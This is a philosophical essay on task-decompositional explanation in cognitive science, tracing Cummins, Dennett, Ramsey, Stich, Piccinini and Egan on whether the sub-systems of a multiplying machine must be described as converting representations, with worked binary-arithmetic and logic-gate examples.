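# Task-decompositional explanation and the stability of representational content

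## Explaining a capacity by dividing it among parts

A task-decompositional explanation of how a system performs a task divides the task into simpler ones and assigns these to organised parts of the system. For example, a calculator might multiply by using one component to add and another to count how many additions remain. Such explanations are common in cognitive science, which studies thought and perception as information processing. To explain how people recognise faces or understand sentences, researchers divide the work among sub-systems and identify each one by the simpler task it performs.

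In many of these explanations, the sub-systems pass representations to one another. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses as a stand-in for it. For example, the adder inside a multiplier is described as receiving states that stand for numbers and producing a state that stands for their sum. The philosopher William Ramsey argued in 2007 that the explanation has to describe its sub-systems this way. If he is right, it matters a lot whether a state stands for the same thing in the sub-system that produces it and in the next one, which uses it.

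### Functional analysis

The standard account of such explanations comes from Robert Cummins. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argued that the heart's pumping explains how a larger system, the circulatory system, carries food, oxygen and wastes around the body. Most earlier philosophers had taken the statement that the heart's function is to circulate the blood as an explanation of why vertebrates have hearts. Cummins objected that we can infer from blood circulating at most that something circulates it, which could be an artificial pump. He also argued that what a heart does is not among the causes of its presence, though philosophers who tie functions to natural selection would dispute this.

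For Cummins, a capacity is a kind of disposition. A thing has a disposition if it would behave in a certain way were certain events to occur, as salt would dissolve if someone put it in water. A general law is enough to explain some dispositions. For example, certain objects rise when released under water because the upward force of the water exceeds their weight. The explanation does not refer to their internal organisation. For other dispositions, Cummins described what he called the analytical strategy, which analyses a disposition *d* into further dispositions *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ of the system or its components, such that a "programmed" exercise of these amounts to an exercise of *d*. "Programmed" means only that a flow chart could specify how they are organised.

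His plainest case is an assembly line. Take a line that makes bicycles. One station fits the wheels to the frame, the next hangs the chain, another attaches the brakes. No station can make a bicycle, but the line can, because each station can do its own job and the jobs happen in the right order. The worker who fits the wheels can presumably also whistle and drive a car. His function on the line is whichever of his capacities helps to explain what the line produces. Cummins turned this into a definition, which in slightly simplified form runs:

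> A part *x* of a system *s* functions as a φ-er, relative to an analysis *A* of *s*'s capacity to ψ, exactly when *x* can φ in *s* and *A* succeeds in explaining *s*'s capacity to ψ partly by citing that fact about *x*.

A part has a function only relative to an analysis, and some analyses are hardly worth giving. A functional analysis could cite the heart's throbbing as contributing to the noise of the circulatory system, which it does, but the two capacities are so alike that the analysis would explain almost nothing. Cummins held that an analysis is more interesting the less sophisticated the parts' capacities are than the whole's, the more they differ from it in type, and the more complex the organisation needed to produce the whole's capacity from theirs. He admitted that these are differences of degree and that they provide no sharp line.

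One can also divide a capacity into simpler ones without dividing the system into parts. Someone who multiplies 27 by 32 on paper multiplies 2 by 7, carries a 1, and eventually adds 5 and 1 in the tens column on the way to 864. These steps explain how the person gets the answer, but they do not imply that the person's brain has a part for multiplying 2 by 7. The example comes from Cummins's 1983 book on psychological explanation. *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology* (Atkinson, 1998) uses it to distinguish capacity analysis from componential analysis. Capacity analysis divides what a whole system does into other things that the same whole system does, as a recipe divides baking a cake into steps that one cook performs. Componential analysis assigns the work to components. Task-decompositional explanation belongs with componential analysis, so an explanation of a machine's multiplication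 that cites an adder inside it is false if the machine has no adder.

### Where the division has to stop

An explanation of this kind would be worthless if every part raised the original question again. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made this objection in 1949 to theories that explain intelligent behaviour by inner mental processes. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* calls the difficulty Ryle's regress. A psychologist who explains memory by several smaller memory functions must then explain each of those, and so on without end. In the crudest version, a little man in the head, or homunculus, looks at the pictures that the eyes send in, and someone must then explain how he sees. Dennett (1974), in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, stated the general rule that psychology must not explain intelligence in terms of intelligence.

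Daniel Dennett's remedy was to keep the homunculi and make them stupider. In a passage from *Brainstorms* (1978), which Dennett (2008) quotes and still largely endorses in *Competition in the brain*, a programmer divides a computer into sub-systems with demanding jobs such as evaluating and remembering. The programmer then divides each sub-system into less clever ones, and continues until the remaining workers only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. William Lycan similarly required the members of the inner team to be narrower specialists with less talent than the whole. In Lycan's hierarchy, which Johnson (2009) sets out and criticises in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, dividing psychological entities leads down to neurobiological ones.

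Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, gives a second reason why an analysis must end in capacities whose physical realisation we can explain. Until it does, we have no reason to think that it describes how this particular system does the task, rather than one way some system might do it.

Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, connects the demand that parts be stupider than the whole with Molière's joke about the doctor who explains that a potion brings sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The worry is that an explanation might merely repeat what it set out to explain, but a part can be cleverer than the whole without this happening. Many washing machines contain a processor that could do far more than run a wash, and the processor still helps to explain how the machine washes, since an engineer can explain the processor in turn. It seems to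 be enough that the chain of explanations ends in machinery. Making each part simpler than the last is the usual way to get there, and probably the only practical one for anything as complicated as a mind.

Dennett later revised his view of brains, deciding that he had stopped the decomposition too early, because neurons compete with one another for energy and influence, unlike computer circuits. His earlier account also leaves a different question open, because the workers at its lowest level are adders and subtractors, which need no intelligence but do seem to need numbers to work on.

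### What makes a machine an adder

The worker who fits wheels on the bicycle line handles physical objects, so an observer can describe what enters and leaves his station without asking what any of it stands for. An adder cannot handle numbers in that way, because numbers are not physical things. Cummins explained how a machine can still add in *Interpretational Semantics*, a chapter published in 1989.

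Addition is a function that takes a pair of numbers to their sum. A calculator has a function of its own, call it *g*, which takes sequences of button presses to states of the display. The two are different functions, since one relates numbers and the other relates physical events. What connects them is an interpretation, *I*, a rule that assigns numbers to button presses and to displays. The calculator adds if there is an interpretation such that

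*g*(*x*) = *y* if and only if +(*I*(*x*)) = *I*(*y*).

Suppose someone presses 2, plus, 3, equals, and the display shows "5". The interpretation maps the presses to the pair (2, 3) and the display to the number five, which is their sum. When the same interpretation works for every sum in the machine's range, the machine's physical transitions count as additions. In Cummins's terms, the machine *satisfies* *g* and thereby *instantiates* addition.

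A machine can add under an interpretation other than the one printed on its buttons. Suppose a technician crosses the display wires so that "7" lights up wherever "5" should, and vice versa. The display would mislead anyone who read it in the ordinary way, but the machine would still add under an interpretation on which "7" stands for five and "5" for seven. Cummins concluded from cases like this that there is no further fact about an adding machine representing numbers beyond the match between *g* and addition, so in the more important sense the machine represents numbers because it adds. Other philosophers set a more demanding condition, that the system itself must use a state as standing for something.

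People press the adder's buttons and read its display, but some states inside a machine have no user. When the adder is part of a machine that multiplies by repeated addition, the machine computes 3 times 4 by adding 4 to 0 to get 4, then 4 to 4 to get 8, then 4 to 8 to get 12. Nobody enters the 8 or reads it. One step produces that state and the next step uses it. Explaining how the machine multiplies may require that the state stand for eight, or it may be enough to say what physically causes the state and what the state causes in turn, as some who favour mechanistic accounts of computation hold. The question doesn't arise on the bicycle line, because only a frame with wheels on it passes from one station to the next.

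### Vehicle and content

A representation's *vehicle* is the physical or formal state that stands for something, such as a voltage, a numeral or the position of a cog. Its *content* is what the vehicle stands for. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes mental representations as physical things with meaning, and uses "content" for the objects, properties and conditions that a representation is about. In one of his examples, a thought about dinner has the content that each person needs 150 grams of pasta. Charles Babbage's difference engine, a nineteenth-century calculating machine, represented numbers with gears and cogs, whereas a modern computer uses voltages.

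Vehicle and content can vary independently. The numerals "12" and "XII" are different vehicles with the same content. The numeral "10" is one vehicle that stands for ten in decimal notation and two in binary, so its shape alone does not determine its content.

People's conventions settle which interpretation of a written numeral is right, but it is much less clear what settles this for a state inside a brain or a machine. Shea calls this the content question and reports that it has no agreed answer. The designer's intentions don't always settle it either. Cummins describes a programmer who says that a data structure represents the opponent's hand at bridge. If the program doesn't work, the programmer may have failed to make the structure represent the hand, and the fault may lie in the processes that operate on the structure rather than in the structure itself.

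### Marr's three levels

In work published in 1982, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The *computational* level concerns the system's task, meaning which outputs it has to produce for which inputs, and why. The *algorithmic* level concerns the representations the system uses and the steps that take it from input to output. The *implementation* level concerns the physical machinery that carries out those steps.

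Cummins illustrates the difference between the levels with two machines that multiply. One uses the method that children learn at school, with partial products, and the other adds repeatedly. The machines are the same at the computational level. But the repeated adder takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12, whereas the school method takes roughly the same time for both, since its running time depends on how many digits the multiplier has. Someone could therefore get evidence about the algorithm by timing the machines, without opening either one. Either algorithm could also run on cogs or on transistors. Ron McClamrock makes the corresponding point about amplifiers in his 1991 paper *Marr's Three Levels*. One can explain how resistors, capacitors and other components interact to amplify a signal without knowing what they are made of.

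The claim that a system contains an adder belongs mainly at the algorithmic level. Knowing that the system multiplies does not establish the claim, and neither does a complete wiring diagram until someone works out which states represent which numbers. Capacities outside arithmetic are harder to specify at the computational level. Cummins observes that no single function from board positions to moves counts as playing chess intelligently, because good players choose different moves in the same position.

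### Trained neural networks

The algorithm an artificial neural network uses is hard to identify because nobody wrote it down. A network consists of *units*, simple elements that each have a numerical value called an *activation*. The units are usually arranged in *layers*, and each unit computes its activation from a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. Cummins noted that a programmer can therefore get a network to do a task without knowing how to do it, and may know little more afterwards. The activations of a layer with *n* units form a list of *n* numbers, which can be treated as a point in an *n*-dimensional *activation space*. A *direction* in that space is a pattern of change across the units, in which activations rise or fall in fixed proportion to one another.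 Researchers looking for vehicles of content in networks often examine directions as well as single units, since a content may be spread over many units and one unit may contribute to several contents. A *language model* is a network that learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Such a model may well continue "27 + 32 =" with "59" although nobody built an adder into it, and researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether training has produced one.

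## When a sub-system has to be described as converting representations

Cummins's condition for adding connects the buttons people press with the display they read. It does not settle whether the states in between, such as the 8 that passes from one step of a multiplication to the next, also stand for numbers. William Ramsey took up such states in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, which examines whether theories in cognitive science have any real use for the notion of representation. He concluded that classical theories do and that most of the newer ones don't. Classical theories treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols according to rules, as in an ordinary computer program. In the book's second chapter, *Representation in classical computational theories*, Ramsey argued that these theories need representations because they explain how a task is done by dividing it among sub-systems,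 not because they have to account for beliefs and desires, as many philosophers had assumed.

### From the task to its parts

The argument itself is in the book's third chapter. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez (2009), in *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?*, state it in a few lines. With its steps separated, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The task that needs explaining is a task on the things that certain symbols stand for, such as numbers or sentences.
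2. A classical theory explains how a system performs the task by dividing it into sub-tasks, each of which a sub-system performs.
3. A sub-system performs one of these sub-tasks only if what it receives and what it produces stand for aspects of the larger task.
4. So the theory has to treat some states inside the system as representations.

The opening premise is the least controversial. A calculator handles numerals, not numbers, so an explanation of it has to show how it gets from a representation of two numbers to a representation of their sum. Similarly, a chess program goes from a representation of the board to a representation of a move. Ramsey thought that nearly all theories of cognition, classical or not, try to explain such conversions.

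This does not yet show that there are any representations inside the system. A box could have a separate wire from every pair of number buttons to the correct lamp, so that pressing 4 and 3 lights the lamp marked 12. The box multiplies small numbers, and its inputs and outputs are representations, but nothing between the buttons and the lamps represents anything. Ramsey accepted that a theory of the mind with no inner representations could prove true even though the mind's inputs and outputs are representations. In his summary of the third chapter, *Two notions of representation in the classical computational framework*, he attributes inner representations to the explanatory strategy of classical theories. So the argument applies only to a system that actually has sub-systems of the kind the theory describes.

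The argument depends mostly on the claim about sub-tasks. A multiplying machine's fan and power supply help it run, but cooling the circuits and keeping the voltage steady are not steps in multiplying. Adding 4 to 8 can be a step in multiplying 4 by 3, because it concerns numbers and its result combines with the results of other steps to give the product. If the states that reached the adder represented temperatures, or nothing at all, what the adder did with them would not be a step in that multiplication. Ramsey called the states that a part like the adder receives and produces *interior input-output representations*.

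Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, reconstructs the argument differently. In his version, classical theories explain the conversion of inputs into outputs as a computation, and computations by their nature take representations and yield representations. Many of a computation's steps are themselves computations, so they need representations of their own. This version therefore depends on the claim that all computation involves representation, which some philosophers deny. The version with sub-tasks depends only on what it takes for one piece of work to be part of another. It seems safer, since it could still hold if some computations turned out to involve no representations.

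The philosopher John Haugeland was a forerunner of Ramsey. In *The nature and plausibility of Cognitivism* (1978), he examined the view that intelligent behaviour can only be explained by internal processes of thought, broadly understood, and asked what style of explanation this view relies on. He started from a system whose inputs and outputs make sense under some interpretation, as the moves of a chess computer do. Such a system is an information-processing system if one can explain how its organised parts produce sensible outputs while keeping to that interpretation throughout. In a chess computer, one part might list the legal moves and another might rank them. Explaining the choice of a good move in this way requires interpreting what passes between the two parts as a list of moves. In *Semantic engines* (1981), Haugeland used "information processing" as a name for the whole approach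 of cognitive science. Ramsey asked the narrower question of which theories are justified in calling their inner states representations.

### Multiplying four by three

Suppose the machine that multiplies by repeated addition has three stores, each holding a row of four voltages, high or low. One store holds the number to multiply, another (the accumulator) holds the running total, and the last (the counter) holds the number of additions left. The machine also has an adder, a subtracter that takes one away, and a part that tests for zero.

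Write 1 for a high voltage and 0 for a low one. The vehicles are then patterns such as 0100. On the binary interpretation, the places count for eight, four, two and one from left to right, so 0100 stands for four and 0011 for three. When someone enters 4 and 3, the machine puts 0100 in the first store, 0000 in the accumulator and 0011 in the counter. The rest goes like this, with contents in brackets:

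| Round | Adder receives | Adder produces | Subtracter receives | Subtracter produces | Zero test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 (zero) and 0100 (four) | 0100 (four) | 0011 (three) | 0010 (two) | go on |
| 2 | 0100 (four) and 0100 (four) | 1000 (eight) | 0010 (two) | 0001 (one) | go on |
| 3 | 1000 (eight) and 0100 (four) | 1100 (twelve) | 0001 (one) | 0000 (zero) | stop |

After each round, the adder's output goes back to the accumulator and the subtracter's output to the counter. So the accumulator runs through 0, 4, 8, 12 while the counter runs through 3, 2, 1, 0.

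In round 2 the adder receives the same vehicle, 0100, twice, and both times it represents four. In the larger task, one four is the running total and the other is the number that the machine is multiplying. The adder treats them alike, but someone explaining the multiplication has to distinguish them, because the running total changes from round to round and the number to multiply does not. Meanwhile, the subtracter turns a representation of two remaining additions into a representation of one.

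So far this describes what happens, without explaining why the last pattern in the accumulator stands for the product. For that, let *m* be the number to multiply and *n* the number to multiply it by. Let *a* be the number that the accumulator stands for, and *c* the number that the counter stands for. Before and after every round,

*a* + *m* × *c* = *m* × *n*.

At the start, *a* is 0 and *c* is *n*, so the equation holds. Each round replaces *a* by *a* + *m* and *c* by *c* − 1. The left side becomes (*a* + *m*) + *m* × (*c* − 1), which still equals *a* + *m* × *c*. When the counter reaches zero, *m* × *c* is zero, so *a* must equal *m* × *n*. For 4 times 3, the left side is 0 + 12, then 4 + 8, then 8 + 4, then 12 + 0.

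The machine's routine is a way of multiplying because this equation holds for any two numbers whose product fits in the accumulator. The letters *a* and *c* refer to the numbers that the patterns in the accumulator and the counter stand for. The equation would make no sense if they referred to the patterns themselves, since one row of voltages can't be multiplied by another. This seems to me the best reason to accept that the explanation needs the middle states to have contents.

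The zero test is a less clear case. It receives a state that stands for a number, and its output is a single voltage that starts another round or stops the machine. One could interpret a high voltage as representing that additions remain, but calling the output a switch would explain the machine just as well. A sub-task can apparently begin with a representation and end with a plain physical effect, so the claim that sub-systems both receive and produce representations is slightly too strong.

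### The job description challenge

Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of his book, required a theory that posits inner representations to show how they function as representations in a physical system, as well as that the explanation needs them. He called the first requirement the job description challenge. He gave the example of a biologist who claims to have found a pump but, when asked how it pumps, says only that it absorbs a certain chemical, which describes a sponge. Likewise, if a "representation" only passes an effect from one place to another, the theory has mislabelled a causal relay.

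Treating "representation" as a technical term that scientists can define as they like would not help. Ramsey imagined someone who claims to have a representational theory of disease but uses "representation" to mean viruses and bacteria. They explain the illness, but representation plays no part in the explanation. His test therefore concerns what a state does *as* a representation.

This is different from asking how a state gets its content. A compass needle stands for north because its position depends on where magnetic north is. Someone could understand that dependence without knowing that people use the needle to find their way, which is what makes the compass a representational device. Driftwood on an empty beach might happen to lie in a pattern that maps the way to a lake, but intuitively it represents nothing until somebody uses it as a map.

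Nobody inside a head or a machine reads its representations the way a person reads a map. If the user of an inner representation has to understand it, the theory has reintroduced the homunculus, but if nothing uses it, it is hard to see why it counts as a representation.

The adder illustrates a position between these alternatives. It uses the 1000 in the accumulator as one of the two numbers to add, without needing any understanding. The 1000's job is to supply eight to a part whose sub-task is addition. Its content matters to that job, because if the state stood for something else, the part would not be adding four to eight.

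How far this meets the challenge depends on what it takes for content to be relevant. The adder's circuits respond to voltages and would respond in the same way if the voltages stood for nothing, so the content has no causal role. Ramsey left open what sort of relevance he required and admitted that applying the test involves a judgement call. Sprevak reads the condition as requiring that content matter either to how the system works or to our best explanation of how it works. On that reading, the adder passes provided that the best explanation of the machine mentions adding, which some critics deny.

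Meeting the challenge does not answer what Shea calls the content question, which is what makes one interpretation of a state the right one. Ramsey thought psychologists could reasonably leave that question to philosophers for now, as long as they could say what the representation does.

### Models, receptors and tacit representation

Classical theories also use representations as parts of an inner model. Ramsey called these representations *S-representations*. His example, as Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez report it, is a person working out how the members of a large family are related. The person writes down the names and joins them with arrows for relations such as "married to" and "child of". By following the arrows, the person can discover that one relative is another's great-uncle without having written that down. Each name stands for someone because of its place in a diagram whose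 structure matches the family's. Morgan (2013) describes several theorists who also treat mental representations as internal models of things outside the system.

A single state can be both part of a model and an interior input-output representation. Sprevak points out that Ramsey's labels mark two ways a theory can come to need representations, and may not pick out two kinds of thing. The counter in the multiplying machine is arguably an example, since it supplies a number to the subtracter and its sequence of states also mirrors the sequence of additions still to come. Sprevak is less convinced by Ramsey's claim that a model gets its content from the structure it shares with its target. The letters on a car's number plate might share a structure with the letters of a dog's name, but neither would represent the other.

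On the *receptor* notion, a state represents a condition because it reliably responds to it. Neuroscientists often describe cells in the visual system this way, as detectors of edges or faces. The counter would qualify, since its state depends on how many additions the machine has done. So would the wear on the machine's switches, although no part of the machine uses the wear to keep count. The philosopher Fred Dretske added a requirement to deal with such cases, that the system must have the state because it responds to the condition. Ramsey replied that the firing pin in a gun meets this requirement too. It responds reliably to the trigger and is in the gun for that reason, but nobody would say that it represents the trigger.

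*Tacit* representation belongs to a system as a whole. The multiplying machine's wiring makes it add as many times as the counter requires, so one might say that the machine tacitly represents multiplication as repeated addition. But no sub-system receives that fact as an input, and no pattern of voltages stands for it. Ramsey thought the machine's ability is simply a disposition, and that calling it a representation adds nothing. Since theories of neural networks mostly relied on the receptor and tacit notions, he concluded that most of them were not really representational, which Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez dispute.

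### Where the requirement applies

Ramsey's claim that a sub-system must be described as converting representations is conditional on how one explains the machine. *Demands on a representational theory* concedes that a purely physical description is always available, just as one can always describe an animal molecule by molecule. A description in terms of representations is always available too, since one can say that a rock believes it ought to sit still. But anyone who explains how a machine multiplies by citing a part that adds numbers has to treat that part's inputs and outputs as standing for numbers. Someone who lists only the voltages has given a different explanation, which may or may not be as good.

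A sub-system has to be described as converting representations only when one cannot say what it does without mentioning what something stands for. Not every sub-system meets this condition.

A heart valve clearly does not have to be described as converting representations, since what enters and leaves it is blood. It opens when the pressure behind it is higher than the pressure in front, and it closes when blood starts to flow back. Together with the squeezing of the chambers, this explains why blood goes round in one direction. Saying that an open valve represents a difference in pressure would not help to explain the circulation, although someone using the receptor notion could say so because the valve responds reliably to pressure. Dividing a task among parts does not make the parts representational either. One can explain digestion by what the stomach and the intestines each do, and Shagrir,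 in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, uses stomachs as an example of things that do not compute. He contrasts them with laptops and nervous systems, which he argues compute partly because their states have contents.

A relay is a switch that lets one electrical circuit control another. A weak current runs through a coil and magnetizes it, which closes a contact in a circuit with a stronger current. On a long telegraph line, relays pass on the pulses of a message before they become too faint. The pulses stand for letters, but the relay would repeat gibberish in the same way. To explain how the message travels so far, we need to say that the relay repeats each pulse at greater strength, but not what the pulses mean. The same is true of a part that stores a pattern of voltages and releases it later. We can describe what the store does without knowing what the pattern stands for, though we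 may need to know that to understand the rest of the machine.

Engineers can also build an adder out of relays. Each relay only opens and closes a contact, and the organised group does the adding. This fits Cummins's view that a part has a function relative to an analysis. An explanation of the group's electrical behaviour can treat every part as a switch, while an explanation of how the machine multiplies has to treat the group as working on numbers.

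Some things add without representing anything. Where two streams meet, the flow below the junction is the sum of the flows above it, and certain circuits produce a voltage equal to the sum of two other voltages. These are sums of physical quantities, and a physical description covers them completely. In round 2, by contrast, the binary adder receives two patterns with one high voltage each and produces a pattern with one high voltage. Nothing physical in the output is the sum of what went in. The output 1000 is the sum of 0100 and 0100 only because of what the places stand for.

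Even when a device physically adds two quantities, it may not add the numbers they represent. If someone lays two ordinary rulers edge to edge, with the zero of the upper one against the 2 of the lower one, the 3 on the upper ruler is against the 5 on the lower one, so the rulers have added 2 and 3. On the scales of a slide rule, the distance from the 1 to any number is proportional to that number's logarithm. With the upper 1 against the lower 2, the upper 3 is against the lower 6, so the slide rule has multiplied 2 and 3. In both cases the user has laid one length after another, but the operations differ because the lengths stand for different numbers. Nobody could tell which operation the device performs by measuring the lengths alone.

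The same considerations apply to parts that work on words or places. Suppose a program for analysing sentences has a part that finds the grammatical category of each word. Given "dog", it produces a state that stands for the category of nouns. Neither the word nor the category passes through the circuits, so one cannot describe this part as finding categories without saying what its states stand for. Similarly, a navigation system might have a part that works out the distance between two positions. Its states stand for the positions and the distance, which are not themselves inside it.

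As an explanation divides a system into smaller and smaller parts, it eventually stops needing representational contents. The adder in the multiplying machine consists of smaller circuits, each of which adds the digits in one place and carries a digit to the next. This description still treats voltages as standing for digits. But these circuits consist of transistors, and an engineer can explain how a transistor switches in terms of charge and current.

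## Whether the explanation could do without contents

An engineer could try to explain the multiplying machine entirely in terms of the charge and current in its transistors, without saying what any of its states stand for. Several philosophers have argued that cognitive science should explain cognition in roughly this way. The main difficulty for them is that a complete physical description of a device can leave open which task the device performs, as the slide rule illustrates.

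### One device, two tasks

Take a sealed box with two dials and a display. When someone sets the dials to the numerals *a* and *b*, the display shows the numeral for *a* + *b*, so 3 and 4 give 7. If every numeral stands for the number it usually stands for, the box adds. But suppose that the numeral *n* stands for 2ⁿ, the product of *n* twos. Then 3 stands for 8, 4 stands for 16 and 7 stands for 128. Since 8 times 16 is 128, the box has multiplied. It will do so at any setting, because

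2ᵃ × 2ᵇ = 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ.

On the second interpretation, the box can multiply only powers of two, but it never gets those products wrong. The box works the same way on both interpretations. Addition seems like the real task because the numerals are familiar. If we painted a different colour over each numeral, the box would take two colours as input and return a third, and someone who knew all its wiring would have little reason to prefer either interpretation.

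The same thing happens with *logic gates*, the small circuits from which engineers build digital adders. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is. Suppose a circuit's output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. The circuit is an AND gate if a high voltage stands for 1, but an OR gate if a low voltage stands for 1, since the output is low whenever at least one input is low.

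Two gates make a *half adder*, which adds two binary digits. One is an XOR ("exclusive or") gate, which produces the sum digit; its output is high when exactly one input is high. The other is the circuit just described, which produces the carry digit. The next table shows what the half adder computes when the meanings assigned to the voltages change.

| Input voltages | Carry and sum voltages | If high stands for 1 | If low stands for 1 |
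|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low, low | 0 and 0 give 00 (zero) | 1 and 1 give 11 (three) |
| low, high | low, high | 0 and 1 give 01 (one) | 1 and 0 give 10 (two) |
| high, low | low, high | 1 and 0 give 01 (one) | 0 and 1 give 10 (two) |
| high, high | high, low | 1 and 1 give 10 (two) | 0 and 0 give 01 (one) |

If low is read as 1, the device outputs 3 for 1 + 1. Its other outputs are also one too high, so it computes the function *a* + *b* + 1. Someone who wanted the sum of two digits could not use it.

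Some circuits perform the same operation even when the digits assigned to the two voltages are reversed. A *full adder* adds three digits, one of them carried from the place to its right, and it adds correctly whichever voltage stands for 1. If the three inputs add up to *s* on one interpretation, they add up to 3 − *s* on the other, and the number given by the two output digits also changes from *s* to 3 − *s*. So the wiring can determine that a circuit adds without determining what its states stand for. The voltages still have to stand for digits in one of these two ways, because if they stood for nothing, the circuit would have no digits to add.

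### Stich's syntactic psychology

In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), the philosopher Stephen Stich proposed that psychologists classify inner states by their form and how they cause one another, instead of by what they are about, and leave the rest of computational psychology as it is. Ramsey sets out Stich's reasons in *Representation in classical computational theories*. What a belief is about depends on relations between the believer and the world, so sorting by content can separate states that have the same effects or group states that have different effects. Stich also thought that we ascribe beliefs by imagining what we would say in the other person's situation. This method makes the ascriptions vague and fails with people who are very unlike us, such as young children.

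In one of Stich's examples, a woman smells smoke and runs out of a building. We would ordinarily say she believed the building was on fire and wanted to leave if it was. Stich instead describes her as having a lasting state of the form "if F, then L", of the type we would call a desire. Breathing in smoke causes a state of the form I, of the type we would call a belief. This state and a lasting state of the form "if I, then N" together cause a state of the form N, and further steps like this end with her running. The letters need not stand for anything. A syntactic account of the multiplying machine would likewise include the rule that 1000 in the accumulator and 0100 in the first store lead to 1100 in the accumulator, with a similar rule for every other pair of patterns.

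Defenders of content have not always answered Stich well. The philosopher Ned Block objected that if a more detailed account is always better, psychologists should abandon syntax too and describe the molecules. Ramsey pointed out that Stich was comparing two ways of sorting the same states, not a higher level of description with a lower one. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that we need contents to see thinking as rational. Ramsey answered that this depends on what "rational" means. If it means following the rules of logic, those rules apply to symbols whatever they stand for. If it means acting on beliefs and desires, Pylyshyn is assuming the kind of explanation that Stich wanted to give up. Defenders also have to show that contents allow generalisations worth having, not just some that syntax misses, because any way of sorting states allows some of those.

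Contents arguably contribute to the explanation of the multiplying machine, since they explain why the last pattern in the accumulator is always the product. A follower of Stich could reply that it is enough to interpret the patterns people enter and the pattern they read at the end. With stores of four places, there are only 76 pairs of numbers whose product fits in the accumulator, so one could trace the patterns for each pair and check the answer. This would show that the machine multiplies, but not why it does, and one would have to start again for a machine with longer stores.

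A better syntactic explanation would define pattern operations that mirror addition and multiplication, and prove a general result about them. To draw a conclusion about numbers from this result, one still has to interpret the patterns, and the interpretation of the inputs and outputs already covers the intermediate patterns. For example, the 1000 in the accumulator after the second round is the same pattern that the machine gives as its answer to 4 times 2. So leaving the intermediate patterns uninterpreted doesn't reduce the amount of interpretation needed for this machine. It might reduce it for a machine whose internal code appeared neither on its keys nor on its display.

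Stich's complaints about belief also have little force here, because we don't decide that 1000 stands for eight in an accumulator by imagining ourselves in its place. Shea argues that even where we can identify the causes of behaviour in neural terms, we understand why they produce that kind of behaviour only if we know what the neural activity is about. Suppose a physiologist could explain every muscle contraction in the arm of someone reaching for a cup. To explain why the hand arrives at the cup and not beside it, the physiologist would still have to relate the person's brain activity to the cup's location.

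### Computation without representation

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defends a mechanistic account of what makes a physical process a computation. On this account, a mechanism computes if it has the function of processing vehicles according to a rule that depends only on differences between them. The vehicles don't have to stand for anything.

Many devices fit this description. Suppose a factory saw has two safety guards, each of which raises the voltage on a wire when it is shut. A circuit lets the motor run only if both voltages are high. To explain why the saw stops when a worker lifts a guard, we need the circuit's rule and some facts about guards and motors. It doesn't matter whether a high voltage stands for 1, 0, or anything at all. Someone who holds the mechanistic account can treat the reversal of the AND gate in the same way. The circuit follows one rule, that the output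 is high only when both inputs are high, and "AND" and "OR" are two labels for that rule.

This may well be right about computation. If so, it defeats Sprevak's version of Ramsey's argument, which relies on the claim that computations by their nature take representations as inputs and produce them as outputs. It doesn't affect the version that relies on sub-tasks. The box with painted dials could count as computing because it follows a rule for combining colours, but that rule is not addition. An explanation can therefore leave the colours uninterpreted if it requires only a part that computes, but not if it requires a part that adds.

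One could avoid this by redescribing the larger task as well, so that a calculator's job is to show certain marks after certain others. Ramsey's argument would then not apply, because there would be no numbers to account for. But people buy calculators because the marks stand for prices and distances, and psychologists usually want to know how people work out a price, not only how they come to write certain marks.

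Piccinini does not think that cognitive science can do without representations. In *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, a review of Ramsey's book, he doubted that interior input-output representations are robust enough for cognitive science to rely on. He wanted to support them with something like Dretske's notion, on which a system recruits a state because the state carries information about some condition. In the discussion below the review, Ramsey complained that philosophers concentrate too much on how a state gets its content and too little on how it functions as a representation. In the multiplying machine, carrying information could hardly give the 1000 its content anyway, since the number eight does not cause anything.

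### Mathematical content and the gloss

Frances Egan (2014), in *How to Think about Mental Content*, accepts that a computational theory needs some contents but argues that it needs fewer than most philosophers suppose. Her examples are real theories. One of them, from the neuroscientists Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise, explains how a person reaches for an object by dividing the task into three computations:

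1. From the angles of the joints, the brain computes where the hand is, in coordinates centred on the eyes.
2. It subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target, which gives the movement the hand has to make.
3. From this movement, it computes how the joint angles have to change.

Suppose the hand is 10 centimetres to the left of where the person is looking and 20 below it, and the target is 15 to the right and 5 below. If left and down are negative, the second step subtracts (−10, −20) from (15, −5) and gets (25, 15), so the hand has to move 25 centimetres to the right and 15 up. Egan observes that a sailor could use the same subtraction to steer for buried treasure, given the positions of the ship and the treasure relative to the home port.

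Egan concludes that, according to the theory, the brain's subtracter is the mechanism it is because it subtracts one vector from another. Its inputs represent two vectors and its output represents their difference. Egan calls this *mathematical content* and holds that the input and output states have it essentially. She calls contents such as the position of the hand *cognitive contents* and assigns them to an "intentional gloss" that accompanies the theory. The gloss connects the mathematics with the ability that the theorist set out to explain.

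Egan calls cognitive content a gloss because it can change while the mathematics stays the same. Marr described a filter in the visual system that smooths the image on the retina and computes how sharply the light changes across it. The same filter in an ear would compute the same function on sound. Egan also imagines a visual mechanism whose states correspond to the edges of objects here, but would correspond to shadows on a planet where light behaves differently. A theorist could write one textbook for both planets by inventing a word that covers edges and shadows, but readers on each planet would find the book harder to use. Egan takes this to show that such contents depend partly on convenience. She thinks other natural relations don't select a single content either. For example, a frog snaps at small dark moving things, which are usually flies and usually food, and no causal relation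 determines whether its visual states represent small dark moving things, flies or food.

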